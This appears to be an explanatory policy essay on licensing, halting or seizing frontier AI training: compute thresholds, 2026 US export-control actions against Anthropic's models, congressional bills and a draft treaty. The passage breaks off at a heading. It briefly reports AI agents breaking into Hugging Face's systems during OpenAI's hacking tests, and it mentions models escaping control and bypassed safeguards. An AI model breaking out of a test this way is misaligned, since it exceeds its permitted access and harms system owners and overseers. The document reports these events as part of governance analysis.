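# Halting, Licensing or Seizing Frontier AI Training and Research: Can It Be Done?

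## What frontier AI training needs, and three ways to control it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and the work that produces them. A few private companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do most of that work in large data centres that they own or rent. A government that wants to control it can require a licence before anyone trains a large model, forbid such training temporarily or permanently, or take over the laboratories, machines and inventions. How well any of these measures can work depends on how developers make a model and on what remains once they have made it.

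### Training, post-training and inference

Nearly all current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly feed the network text, images or other data, compare its output with the right answer (for a language model, mostly the next word of a passage) and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. A training run is the computation that turns data into finished weights.

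In post-training, which follows, developers train the model further so that it obeys instructions or reasons at greater length, usually with far less computing. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives the example of Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. In one step, its developers collected pairs of answers and trained the model to prefer the better one in each pair. That took about 5 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, or one 80,000th of the 4 × 10²⁵ used in the original training. The average test score rose only from 58.2 to 61.2, but Erben and colleagues caution that steps using this little computing can substantially improve particular abilities, including risky ones.

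Running a finished model is called inference, and a single copy needs little hardware. In *MLSYSIM* (2026), a paper on simulating AI systems, the weights of a Meta model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes and fit on two H100s, which are NVIDIA AI processors. Frontier models are larger, but they too need far less hardware to run than to train. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, so a government that fears a model has its best chance of stopping it before training ends.

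Every training run uses data, algorithms and compute. Data is what the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods, including the design of the network, and better ones reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Compute is the computing work, or the hardware capacity to do it. People supply the skill to combine them, and sometimes skill alone advances the field. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, used about as much data and compute as others already had. Still, adding compute has been the most reliable way to improve models. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve as compute, data and model size grow. These "scaling laws" predict the error well, but are less good at predicting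 particular skills.

### How to calculate the size of a run

Engineers give the size of a training run as its total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of them one arithmetic step. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the method page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, sets out the sum:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

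Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Chips fall short of their peak because they spend part of their time waiting for memory and for one another. Epoch AI estimates that utilisation is usually 30 to 50 per cent in large runs.

Analysts commonly measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", after NVIDIA's H100 chip. NVIDIA (2024) lists the chip's speed as 2,000 trillion operations per second in a number format common in training, but that figure assumes a shortcut that skips zeros in the network. Without the shortcut, the speed halves to about 10¹⁵. At 40 per cent utilisation, one chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second and 10,000 chips do 4 × 10¹⁸, so a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes them 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The same run would take 39 days at 30 per cent utilisation and 23 days at 50 per cent. Forty per cent is realistic, since *The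 Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 38 to 43 per cent on as many as 16,384 H100s.

A developer with half the chips can finish the same training run in twice the time, so a rule that counts only chips will miss a developer who is prepared to wait. Proposals for control therefore distinguish FLOP, which measures the size of a run, from FLOP per second, which measures the speed of a cluster of chips. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) mentions 10²⁰ FLOP per second as a typical limit for a cluster. That is the peak speed of 100,000 H100s, which would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

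Developers have pulled on every part of the formula. According to Epoch AI, training compute has grown about 4.2-fold a year, as developers used some 1.7 times as many chips each year, chips 1.4 times as fast, and runs 1.5 times as long. (The three factors multiply to slightly less than the total because the records have gaps.) OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and its GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much, by the figures of Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. (The initials stand for the International Atomic Energy Agency and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.)

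One can also estimate training compute without looking at the hardware. For an ordinary language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the word fragments of the training text. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations when the network makes a prediction and about four more when the computer works out the correction. So 91 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion tokens, a combination that *MLSYSIM* gives as efficient, make about 10²⁴ FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates and found that they differ by a factor of about 1.4. That hardly matters for a rule whose steps are powers of ten, though a developer just under a limit by one method could be over it by the other.

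### Why policy settled on compute

The standard case for governing AI through its hardware comes from a February 2024 paper by Sastry and colleagues, a group of nineteen from OpenAI, universities and policy institutes. The paper compared the inputs to AI as ways to control it, rating how easily an outsider can detect each input, measure it and keep others from getting it, and how few suppliers it has. Compute scored "high" on all four counts, while data, algorithms and talent did not score "high" on any.

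The reasons are mostly physical. Servers for the 10,000 chips in the example above draw about 13 megawatts before cooling and networking, at 10.2 kilowatts per eight-chip server. An installation like that needs a building, permits and a grid connection. Whoever holds a chip can cut off its users, and a chip can do only one job at a time. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed. Very few firms can make advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds.

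By contrast, anyone can copy an algorithm for free once it is published. Sastry and colleagues note that the United States government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. People are hard to measure, and their rights, including freedom of thought and association, limit how far a state may steer their work.

Regulating compute also allows earlier action, because a developer knows roughly how large a training run will be before it starts, whereas a model's abilities often become clear only after training or release. If a regulator waits for proof of danger, someone may already have copied the weights.

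All this makes compute the most controllable input, but controlling it may not be enough. From outside, a data centre looks much the same whatever its chips are doing, and most of the time they may not be training anything. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that inference took 60 per cent of Google's energy use for machine learning in 2019 to 2021, and 90 per cent of the AI workload at Amazon's cloud business. Better algorithms also make any fixed limit less effective over time. Barnett collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, a range too wide to predict with confidence how long a limit would remain useful.

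Training compute has also become a less reliable guide to a model's ability. Erben and colleagues point to models that perform better when they reason for longer during use, and to training on data generated by other models. Training can also involve much the same arithmetic as inference, as it did for nearly all the computation used to train AlphaGo Zero, an older program that learned Go by playing against itself. It spent about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations searching for each move and only 10¹¹ learning from it.

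### Licence, halt and seizure

How to control frontier AI training had been discussed in working papers for some years, and in 2026 it became a practical question. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, reported in August that AI agents (models that act through software tools with little supervision) had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* for the industry to coordinate the speed of its progress, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, agreed. By then, laboratories had paused some of their own training. A company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, so the question is what a government could compel.

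**Training licence.** The developer loses the freedom to begin without asking. It keeps its chips, its weights and its staff, and if the regulator consents it may go ahead with the run. Belfield describes how this could grow out of a simple duty to notify: a company would submit evidence of the abilities and risks it expects, its security measures and its plans for testing, and the regulator would approve or refuse, as regulators already do with rocket launches and certain high-risk biological experiments. A government can attach the same kind of permission to the release of a finished model. (A patent licence, which will come up later, is a different thing.)

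Under a **halt**, the law forbids training above a stated limit, however careful the developer is. Ownership does not change, smaller runs continue, and the public can still use existing models. Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to the campaign group PauseAI, call their version a "Compute Pause Button" and would build part of it into the chips. Maintaining the ban requires broad controls. In the regime Barnett describes, states would move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres, track new chips from the factory onwards, and restrict research that could make the limit useless.

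**Seizure.** The state takes control or ownership, or both, of a developer's facilities, equipment, weights or inventions. The developer's engineers keep their knowledge, and any copy of the weights beyond the state's reach can still be run. Seizure does not necessarily stop training, since a government might take over a laboratory to train faster. Belfield's proposal for a joint project of the United States, its allies and the companies would also concentrate frontier training in a few secure places, but by agreement.

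In practice the three approaches overlap. A regulator who refuses every application has imposed a halt, and Al Ramiah and colleagues include seizing illicit chips among the penalties that would enforce a halt. Barnett argues that a state needs largely the same monitoring to slow or steer AI development as to stop it, because each requires knowing what the large clusters are doing.

### A nuclear programme and AI research compared

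Much of this thinking borrows from nuclear arms control. Sastry and colleagues liken chips to the centrifuges that enrich uranium, because both are costly, hard to make and open to inspection, and both can serve peaceful or dangerous ends. AI looks easier to control in one respect, the small number of suppliers, though other differences make it harder. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each kind of equipment and material on the nuclear export-control list he examined, but only one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain.

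| | Nuclear weapons programme | Frontier AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Usually a state | Mostly private companies, often on chips they rent from other companies |
| Physical traces | Mines, enrichment plants and radioactive material | Large data centres with heavy power use; the chips give off no radiation |
| Civilian use | Reactor fuel, with a fairly narrow set of uses at each level of enrichment | Search, translation, programming and much else, often in the same data centres |
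| Number of people | An industrial workforce as well as scientists | Few researchers who can advance the frontier, but many people who can run a finished model |
| Ease of copying | Designs copy easily; fissile material does not | Weights copy as a computer file, about one terabyte for the largest open models |

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have objected that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield replies that this is true of the finished model but not of its production, which needs enormous equipment and a great deal of electricity. He is right about production, but the analogy with nuclear weapons stops once the model is trained. Anyone who obtains the model's weights has the product of the whole training run and doesn't need the 10,000 chips that made it, whereas someone who obtains a bomb design still has to find the fissile material, which most who have tried have found very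 hard.

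## Licensing training runs

A government that waits until a company wants to sell a model may act too late, because anyone can copy a finished model. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers download its language model LLaMA, and within a week users had posted the weights on several websites. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) cites this leak as an example of how fast models spread. It argues that requiring a licence to release a dangerous model may not be enough, and that the developer may also need a licence to make it. Neither the European Union nor the United States has adopted a licence for making models, but in 2026 American officials came close to licensing releases, using export controls that Congress had written for other purposes.

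### From application to revocation

A developer has to know before it starts a training run whether it needs permission, so most proposals begin with a compute threshold, the number of FLOP above which the rule applies. Belfield sets it at 10²⁶ and would raise it over time so that it covers only the largest runs, which a company undertakes once or twice a year. A cluster of 10,000 H100s takes 29 days to perform 10²⁵ FLOP and would need about 290 days to perform 10²⁶, so a developer is unlikely to exceed the threshold by accident.

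Legislators have proposed other triggers. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would cover systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train and earned an operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). But a model has no revenue or abilities to measure before it is trained, so triggers based on them can only help decide who needs permission to release a model or keep selling it.

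The most detailed proposal for what an applicant must show is *Certified Safe* (2024), which borrows from the way the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. To get a "training authorization", a company would submit a description of the model, a timetable, a forecast of how the model's abilities will grow during training, and proof that it has the agreed safety and security measures in place. Belfield would require the company to write a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, as the builders and operators of nuclear power plants do. The forecast is the weak part of the application, because scaling laws predict particular skills poorly. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends estimating abilities from checkpoints, the copies that developers save partway through a run. If the forecasts are repeatedly wrong, the regulator learns that the run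 is less predictable than the applicant claimed.

There is less agreement on who should review the application. Anderljung and colleagues leave the choice of agency open, and Belfield expects outside assessors to do much of the early work, with regulators deciding later on. The reviewer also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when it passes. The history of drug regulation shows why. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poison used in antifreeze killed over 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required firms to provide evidence of safety before selling a new drug. But it gave the Food and Drug Administration only 60 days to refuse. After a second disaster, with thalidomide, Congress extended the period to 180 days and required clinical trials. An AI regulator would face even more pressure to decide quickly, because a developer's chips lose value during the review.

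Anderljung and colleagues suggest that a licensed developer should have to protect its model from theft, keep registers of safety incidents and assess the risks before each new run. Deciding how strict to be is difficult. Belfield cites a five-level security scale by the research organisation RAND, in which the top levels are meant to keep out governments. When he wrote in 2024, no company met level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs, so a regulator who required it then would have refused every applicant.

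Under *Certified Safe*, the regulator and the developer would also agree during training on a list of requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. The developer would run the experiments after training, and if the regulator found the results satisfactory, the model would get a "deployment card" with the conditions for its use. The aviation model fits least well here, because engineers know what to measure on a wing, but *Certified Safe* lists writing a complete set of requirements for AI and designing reliable experiments among its main unsolved problems. Another is that a company might use a model internally before anyone has approved it.

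Inspectors need powers to demand information, visit sites and order audits to check that licensees comply. Anderljung and colleagues would also let them impose fines and revoke licences, as banking supervisors do. Belfield would add a requirement for large data centres to report their usage regularly. He would stop any training run that the developer had not declared and, depending on who was to blame, punish the data centre as well as the developer. He also suggests limiting access to advanced chips to companies that join the scheme, which would give them a reason to comply even before an inspection.

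Revoking a license works well during training, when the regulator can order the chips shut down. It also works for a model that people reach only through the developer's servers. It no longer works once the developer has published the weights, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running the model.

Some American rules already require permission at the development stage. Anderljung and colleagues cite experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before testing, and the federal programme for dangerous germs and toxins, whose users must register, undergo security checks and admit inspectors. In 2023 they thought it was too early to license AI development this way, because the burden on developers could be out of proportion to the risk from the models of that time. They would reserve licensing for the most dangerous activities, once there is evidence of large-scale harm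 and weaker measures look inadequate.

### Laws that require notice

The laws that now refer to training compute ask for much less than a licence.

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer must do | Permission needed to train? | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report planned and current runs, security measures and test results to the federal government | No, notice only | Revoked in January 2025 |
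| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | No, notice only | In force |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties only for companies earning over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework, and a report on each new model; report critical incidents to the state | No, notice and publication | In force |
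| New York's RAISE Act (2025) | 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue over $500 million a year | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | No, notice and publication | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

The EU act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", unless its developer persuades the Commission otherwise. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will, so notice can arrive during training. The developer does not have to stop and wait for an answer. The Commission can later demand that a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Withdrawal can be as drastic as refusing a licence, but the burden is on the regulator to act.

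California's law gives the state no equivalent power. Its main tools are publicity and civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It does cover some risks before release, because large developers must send summaries to the state describing how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

The thresholds differ tenfold, so GPT-4, at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the European one but far below the American ones. When *Certified Safe* came out in August 2024, ten months after President Biden's order, no finished model had reached 10²⁶ FLOP. The following month, the Commerce Department proposed a detailed rule for quarterly reports, but it had not completed the rule when President Trump revoked the order.

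### The Anthropic letter and after

On June 2, 2026, after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, in April, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of such abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to determine which models are "covered frontier models". A developer could then voluntarily let the government examine a covered model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

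That clause withholds a new power, but Section 5 of the order preserves whatever authority agencies already have by law. Section 5 also gives companies no right to sue if the government does something the order seems to exclude. Ten days later, the Commerce Department acted under its existing authority.

On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before it could let foreign nationals anywhere in the world use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, its most advanced models. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm Mayer Brown noted in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the restrictions applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees.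 Anthropic had no practical way to tell American users from foreign ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. The company said that officials were worried about ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and that the weaknesses were minor and common to other models.

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" notice, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a given transaction. The bureau has often sent such notices to exporters of chips and chipmaking equipment, typically about particular customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called this notice's breadth unprecedented because it covered every foreign national in the world.

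Bloomberg published the letter on June 16, which made its claimed legal basis public. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Lutnick cited a regulation and a statute. The regulation, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers exports for use by military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. The statute, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither provision clearly fits the order. The letter applied to all countries, not just those the regulation covers, and Lutnick identified no military-intelligence use. On June 18, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) wrote to the department, asking it to confirm that it had relied on § 744.22 and to name every other authority behind the order.

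A more basic doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. The regulations treat the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the model's weights or code. In a 2016 rule the bureau said that potential access to a technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. The government's best answer is probably that a rival can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the replies, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. *Harvard Law Review* counters that an engineer can laboriously work back from compiled software to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat showing compiled software to a foreigner as an export. On that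 reasoning, the department would have much firmer legal grounds for controlling a transfer of the weights than for controlling the public's use of a chatbot.

The government relented before any court ruled. On June 26 Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to go to a list of approved organisations after finding that "appropriate safeguards" were in place, as Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic had in turn promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", according to the letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Lutnick did not explain that phrase. On June 30, eighteen days after the original order, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable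 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

On June 26, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, and Altman wrote that it had done so at the government's request. OpenAI had shared the partners' names with officials. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The voluntary framework that Trump had ordered in June was reportedly complete by early August, but the administration did not publish it.

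In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. In his view, the government now decides what requirements a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it, though no statute provides for this. He objects to the secrecy and lack of limits, but does not claim that the controls on Mythos were necessarily wrong.

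Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads the bureau, gave the administration's account to a House committee in July. He said that the letter rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", and that an "is informed" notice, unlike a licence application, does not need interagency review. He described the June order, with its voluntary framework, as the current policy. But when Representative Ami Bera asked what would happen if the next laboratory did not come forward, Kessler said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", as S&P Global (2026) reported.

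That reply casts doubt on the word "voluntary." Conner's case is strong on releases, although OpenAI may have had its own reasons to cooperate and one government request is weak evidence of a system. The case doesn't extend to training, because nobody had to ask before starting a run, and an American company could still train and use a model with American staff. The power also depends on companies expecting the government to use it again, and a court could remove it by ruling that answering a question is not an export.

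### Proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, Congress had passed none of the main proposals to replace this improvised system with a statute.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, is the closest federal counterpart to the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan were among those who introduced it on July 23. It would require developers of the most advanced models to have risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents, with duties that increase with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The threshold is again 10²⁶, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). No reported provision would require developers to get permission to train. The original text would also stop states from adding their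 own duties on audits, transparency and incident reporting. In November Trahan, a Democrat, circulated an outline that would let stricter state laws stand and would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte, a Republican, had not signed on, and she may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, S. 5061, would make the voluntary preview mandatory. A developer would have to give the NSA a covered model, its weights and the software needed to run it at least 21 days before putting the model on the market, and would have to list the model in a public register. Withholding the model would carry a penalty of at least $100,000 a day. The bill would not create a licensing system, however. As the law firm King & Spalding explains in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory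 Access* (2026), the NSA could only offer guidance, and the developer could release the model on day 22 even if the tests were unfinished. The bill covers models based on what they can do, or could do after modification, and sets no compute threshold. In July the firm thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the session ended.

A third proposal, which Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating, would have let government officials block the release of a model they judged unsafe and let the company challenge them in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relaying a Reuters report). The senators had published no text by mid-September, and by the end of that month the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In November, Cruz was speaking of finding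 common ground in the next Congress.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is mainly a ban, but it also comes closer than any other bill to requiring a full training licence. It would require government authorisation to develop or distribute advanced models and a further approval before deployment, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). The House version sets the threshold at 10²⁵ operations. Both versions are in committee.

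Democrats won both chambers in November, so they will set the agenda from January. Any bill that the outgoing Congress has not passed by then lapses and must be reintroduced. Trump can veto what the new Congress passes. The law firm Crowell & Moring considers both the scope and the timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

The triggers in these bills would leave gaps. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order an AI system slowed or shut down after a serious incident, but it covers only incidents outside structured testing and only systems that a company offers to others. The break-in started inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so the bill as written might well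 not have covered it. If OpenAI had needed a licence to train the model, the regulator would at least have known that it existed.

### Compute as a proxy for danger

Critics say compute thresholds measure the wrong thing. *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), by the machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker, argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing, because better data, better training methods and extra computation when the model is used can all make a small model outperform a large one. Hooker points to Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which beat Falcon, a slightly older model with 180 billion. At an estimated six operations per parameter per training token, Llama's training took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP and Falcon's nearly 4 × 10²⁴, about five times as much. A fixed threshold could therefore cover a large model but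 miss a smaller one that performs better.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler accept much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but they would use training compute only as a first filter, because no other indicator is as easy to check in advance. The filter would select models for closer scrutiny, and tests of those models would then determine what the developer must do. Hooker's examples are weaker evidence against that proposal, because the filter fails only if it misses dangerous models. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters was better than Falcon but was nowhere near the frontier of its day.

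The risk that a compute threshold will miss important changes to a model has grown since 2024, as developers get more out of post-training. The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The preference-training step for Tülu 405B used one 80,000th of the original compute, so a company making a change on that scale would not count as a new provider.

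Recent drafts in Washington have moved towards testing models' abilities directly, as in the NSA's classified benchmark and Warner's bill. Such tests measure danger better than compute does, but the results would come too late for a training licence. Licensing would still depend on a compute threshold, which the government should expect to revise often.

### Large companies and official discretion

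Licensing can also protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. They can afford lawyers and compliance staff, and an inexperienced regulator will ask their engineers for advice. Some suspicion is reasonable because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of approval rules in 2023, and leading AI companies have since proposed an industry-run body to oversee safety standards. Anderljung and colleagues concede the point and recommend help with compliance costs for smaller firms, waiting periods before officials can join the companies they regulated, and enough in-house experts that the regulator need not rely on the industry's word.

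A high threshold answers part of the objection, because a start-up that cannot afford a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would not need a licence. Belfield adds that paperwork would cost a small fraction of what such a run does. Neither reply helps a company about to reach the frontier, the kind of competitor incumbents have most reason to fear. Delay could hurt that company more than fees, so a firm deadline for the regulator would probably help it more than a subsidy.

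The events of June are directly relevant to the fear that officials will abuse a licensing power. When the Commerce Department singled out Anthropic, the government was already in a legal fight with the company, which the Defense Department had moved to label a supply-chain risk. That does not prove retaliation, and Kessler gave a security reason in testimony. But because the letter is secret and the framework is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether the motive was security or retaliation. Conner imagines a president who gives one party's campaign early access to a model, approves a company in which his family has invested, or demands changes to what a model will say as a condition of release.

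Defenders of licensing reply that a statute would constrain officials who now face few limits. It could require published criteria, written reasons and a right of appeal. Anthropic, which says the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process, has drafted a bill along these lines. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a process in which only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that has escaped control.

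A test this strict protects companies from a hostile official but would rarely stop anything. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading laboratories have disclosed came near that scale. A licence shifts the burden of proof to the developer, who must show that the run is safe before the regulator has to show anything. Legislators can limit the regulator's discretion considerably with criteria and appeals, but someone must still judge evidence that experts will dispute.

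### Free speech

American constitutional law restricts licensing most when it applies to speech. Courts call a requirement to get government permission before publishing a "prior restraint" and presume it invalid. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a state board licensing films must decide quickly and, if it refuses a license, must go to court to justify the refusal and get a prompt ruling. If those rules applied to AI models, an open-ended agency review would be unconstitutional.

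Whether First Amendment limits on licensing apply depends on what the government licenses. A ban on publishing weights raises the hardest question. Appeals courts have treated source code as protected expression, but people can read source code and can't read weights. A training run communicates nothing to anyone while it is under way, so the government would call it conduct and rely on *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), which lets a law burden expression incidentally if the law serves a substantial interest unrelated to suppressing speech and goes no further than necessary. Developers would answer with *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court treated creating information as speech, as well as distributing it.

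Although a model's capabilities are a better measure of danger than its training compute, a licensing rule based on compute may be easier to defend in court because it applies regardless of what the model will tell its users. A rule that depends on whether a model can explain how to grow a pathogen looks more like a rule about content, which courts examine far more strictly.

One lawsuit touched on these questions. On June 23, 2026, Legion Legaltech sued over the Anthropic order, arguing that Fable falls within "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some economic sanctions. Lutnick had used a different statute without that exemption, so the argument works only by analogy, though the export rules have a similar exception for software that is already widely available. He lifted the controls a week later, so the court may never have to rule on the argument.

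## Halting training above a compute limit

Unlike a licence, a halt stops even a careful developer from going ahead with a large training run. Debate over a halt is therefore about where to set the limit, what work to still allow and who can lift the limit. The most complete design is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), in which Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues set out a treaty article by article, with the United States and China in charge. All four work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task) to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with today's methods. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not yet exist.

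### The treaty's limits

The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires advance approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Smaller runs need no approval. A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to post-training, which the draft defines to include any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. Lower-precision operations, which developers commonly use to speed up training, count in full toward these limits.

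These rules would have allowed GPT-2 without permission and banned GPT-4, which used twenty times the compute limit. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore set the compute limit slightly below what near-frontier developers were using in August 2025 (DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP). They expected models of that size to be safe with the methods of the time, and wanted to leave some room for those methods to improve.

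That room has probably gone. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training with 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 would produce about the same ability as training with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP did in August 2025, which is more compute than DeepSeek-V3 used. By the draft's reasoning, a treaty signed now would need a lower limit.

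Training runs in the band that needs approval face stricter rules than under any of the licensing proposals. The developer must show the treaty's technical body all its training code and data, with an estimate of the FLOP. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, must each approve the run in writing. The run may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities. It can also exempt work it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

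The post-training ceiling covers models that have already been released. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. No treaty can recall those copies, so the draft tries to stop anyone from improving them much. It would still allow small changes. The preference training for Tülu 405B, for example, used 1/200 of the ceiling, too little even to need approval.

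### Sixteen chips

A limit on FLOP is hard to enforce if people can run large clusters unmonitored. The draft gives governments 120 days to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites that inspectors can visit. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, are linked at more than 25 gigabits per second, or work together on one job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Few individuals own that many, but a university department or a start-up easily might.

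The reason for choosing so small a number is how long a prohibited run would take on the chips left outside. At 40 per cent utilisation, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, so

10²⁴ FLOP ÷ 6.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or about five years.

The lower limits are much easier to break. The same chips reach the post-training ceiling of 10²³ FLOP in six months, and 10²² in 18 days. Scher and colleagues give about a week for 10²², assuming the chips run at full speed. Anyone with half a million dollars could therefore, given enough time, modify an open model well beyond what the treaty allows, and inspectors would have no routine way to notice.

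The five-year figure is also based on today's methods. If the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a model that takes 16 chips five years to train now would take them 20 months with next year's methods and under seven months with the following year's. The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods, which is its most contested provision.

### When the treaty's halt would end

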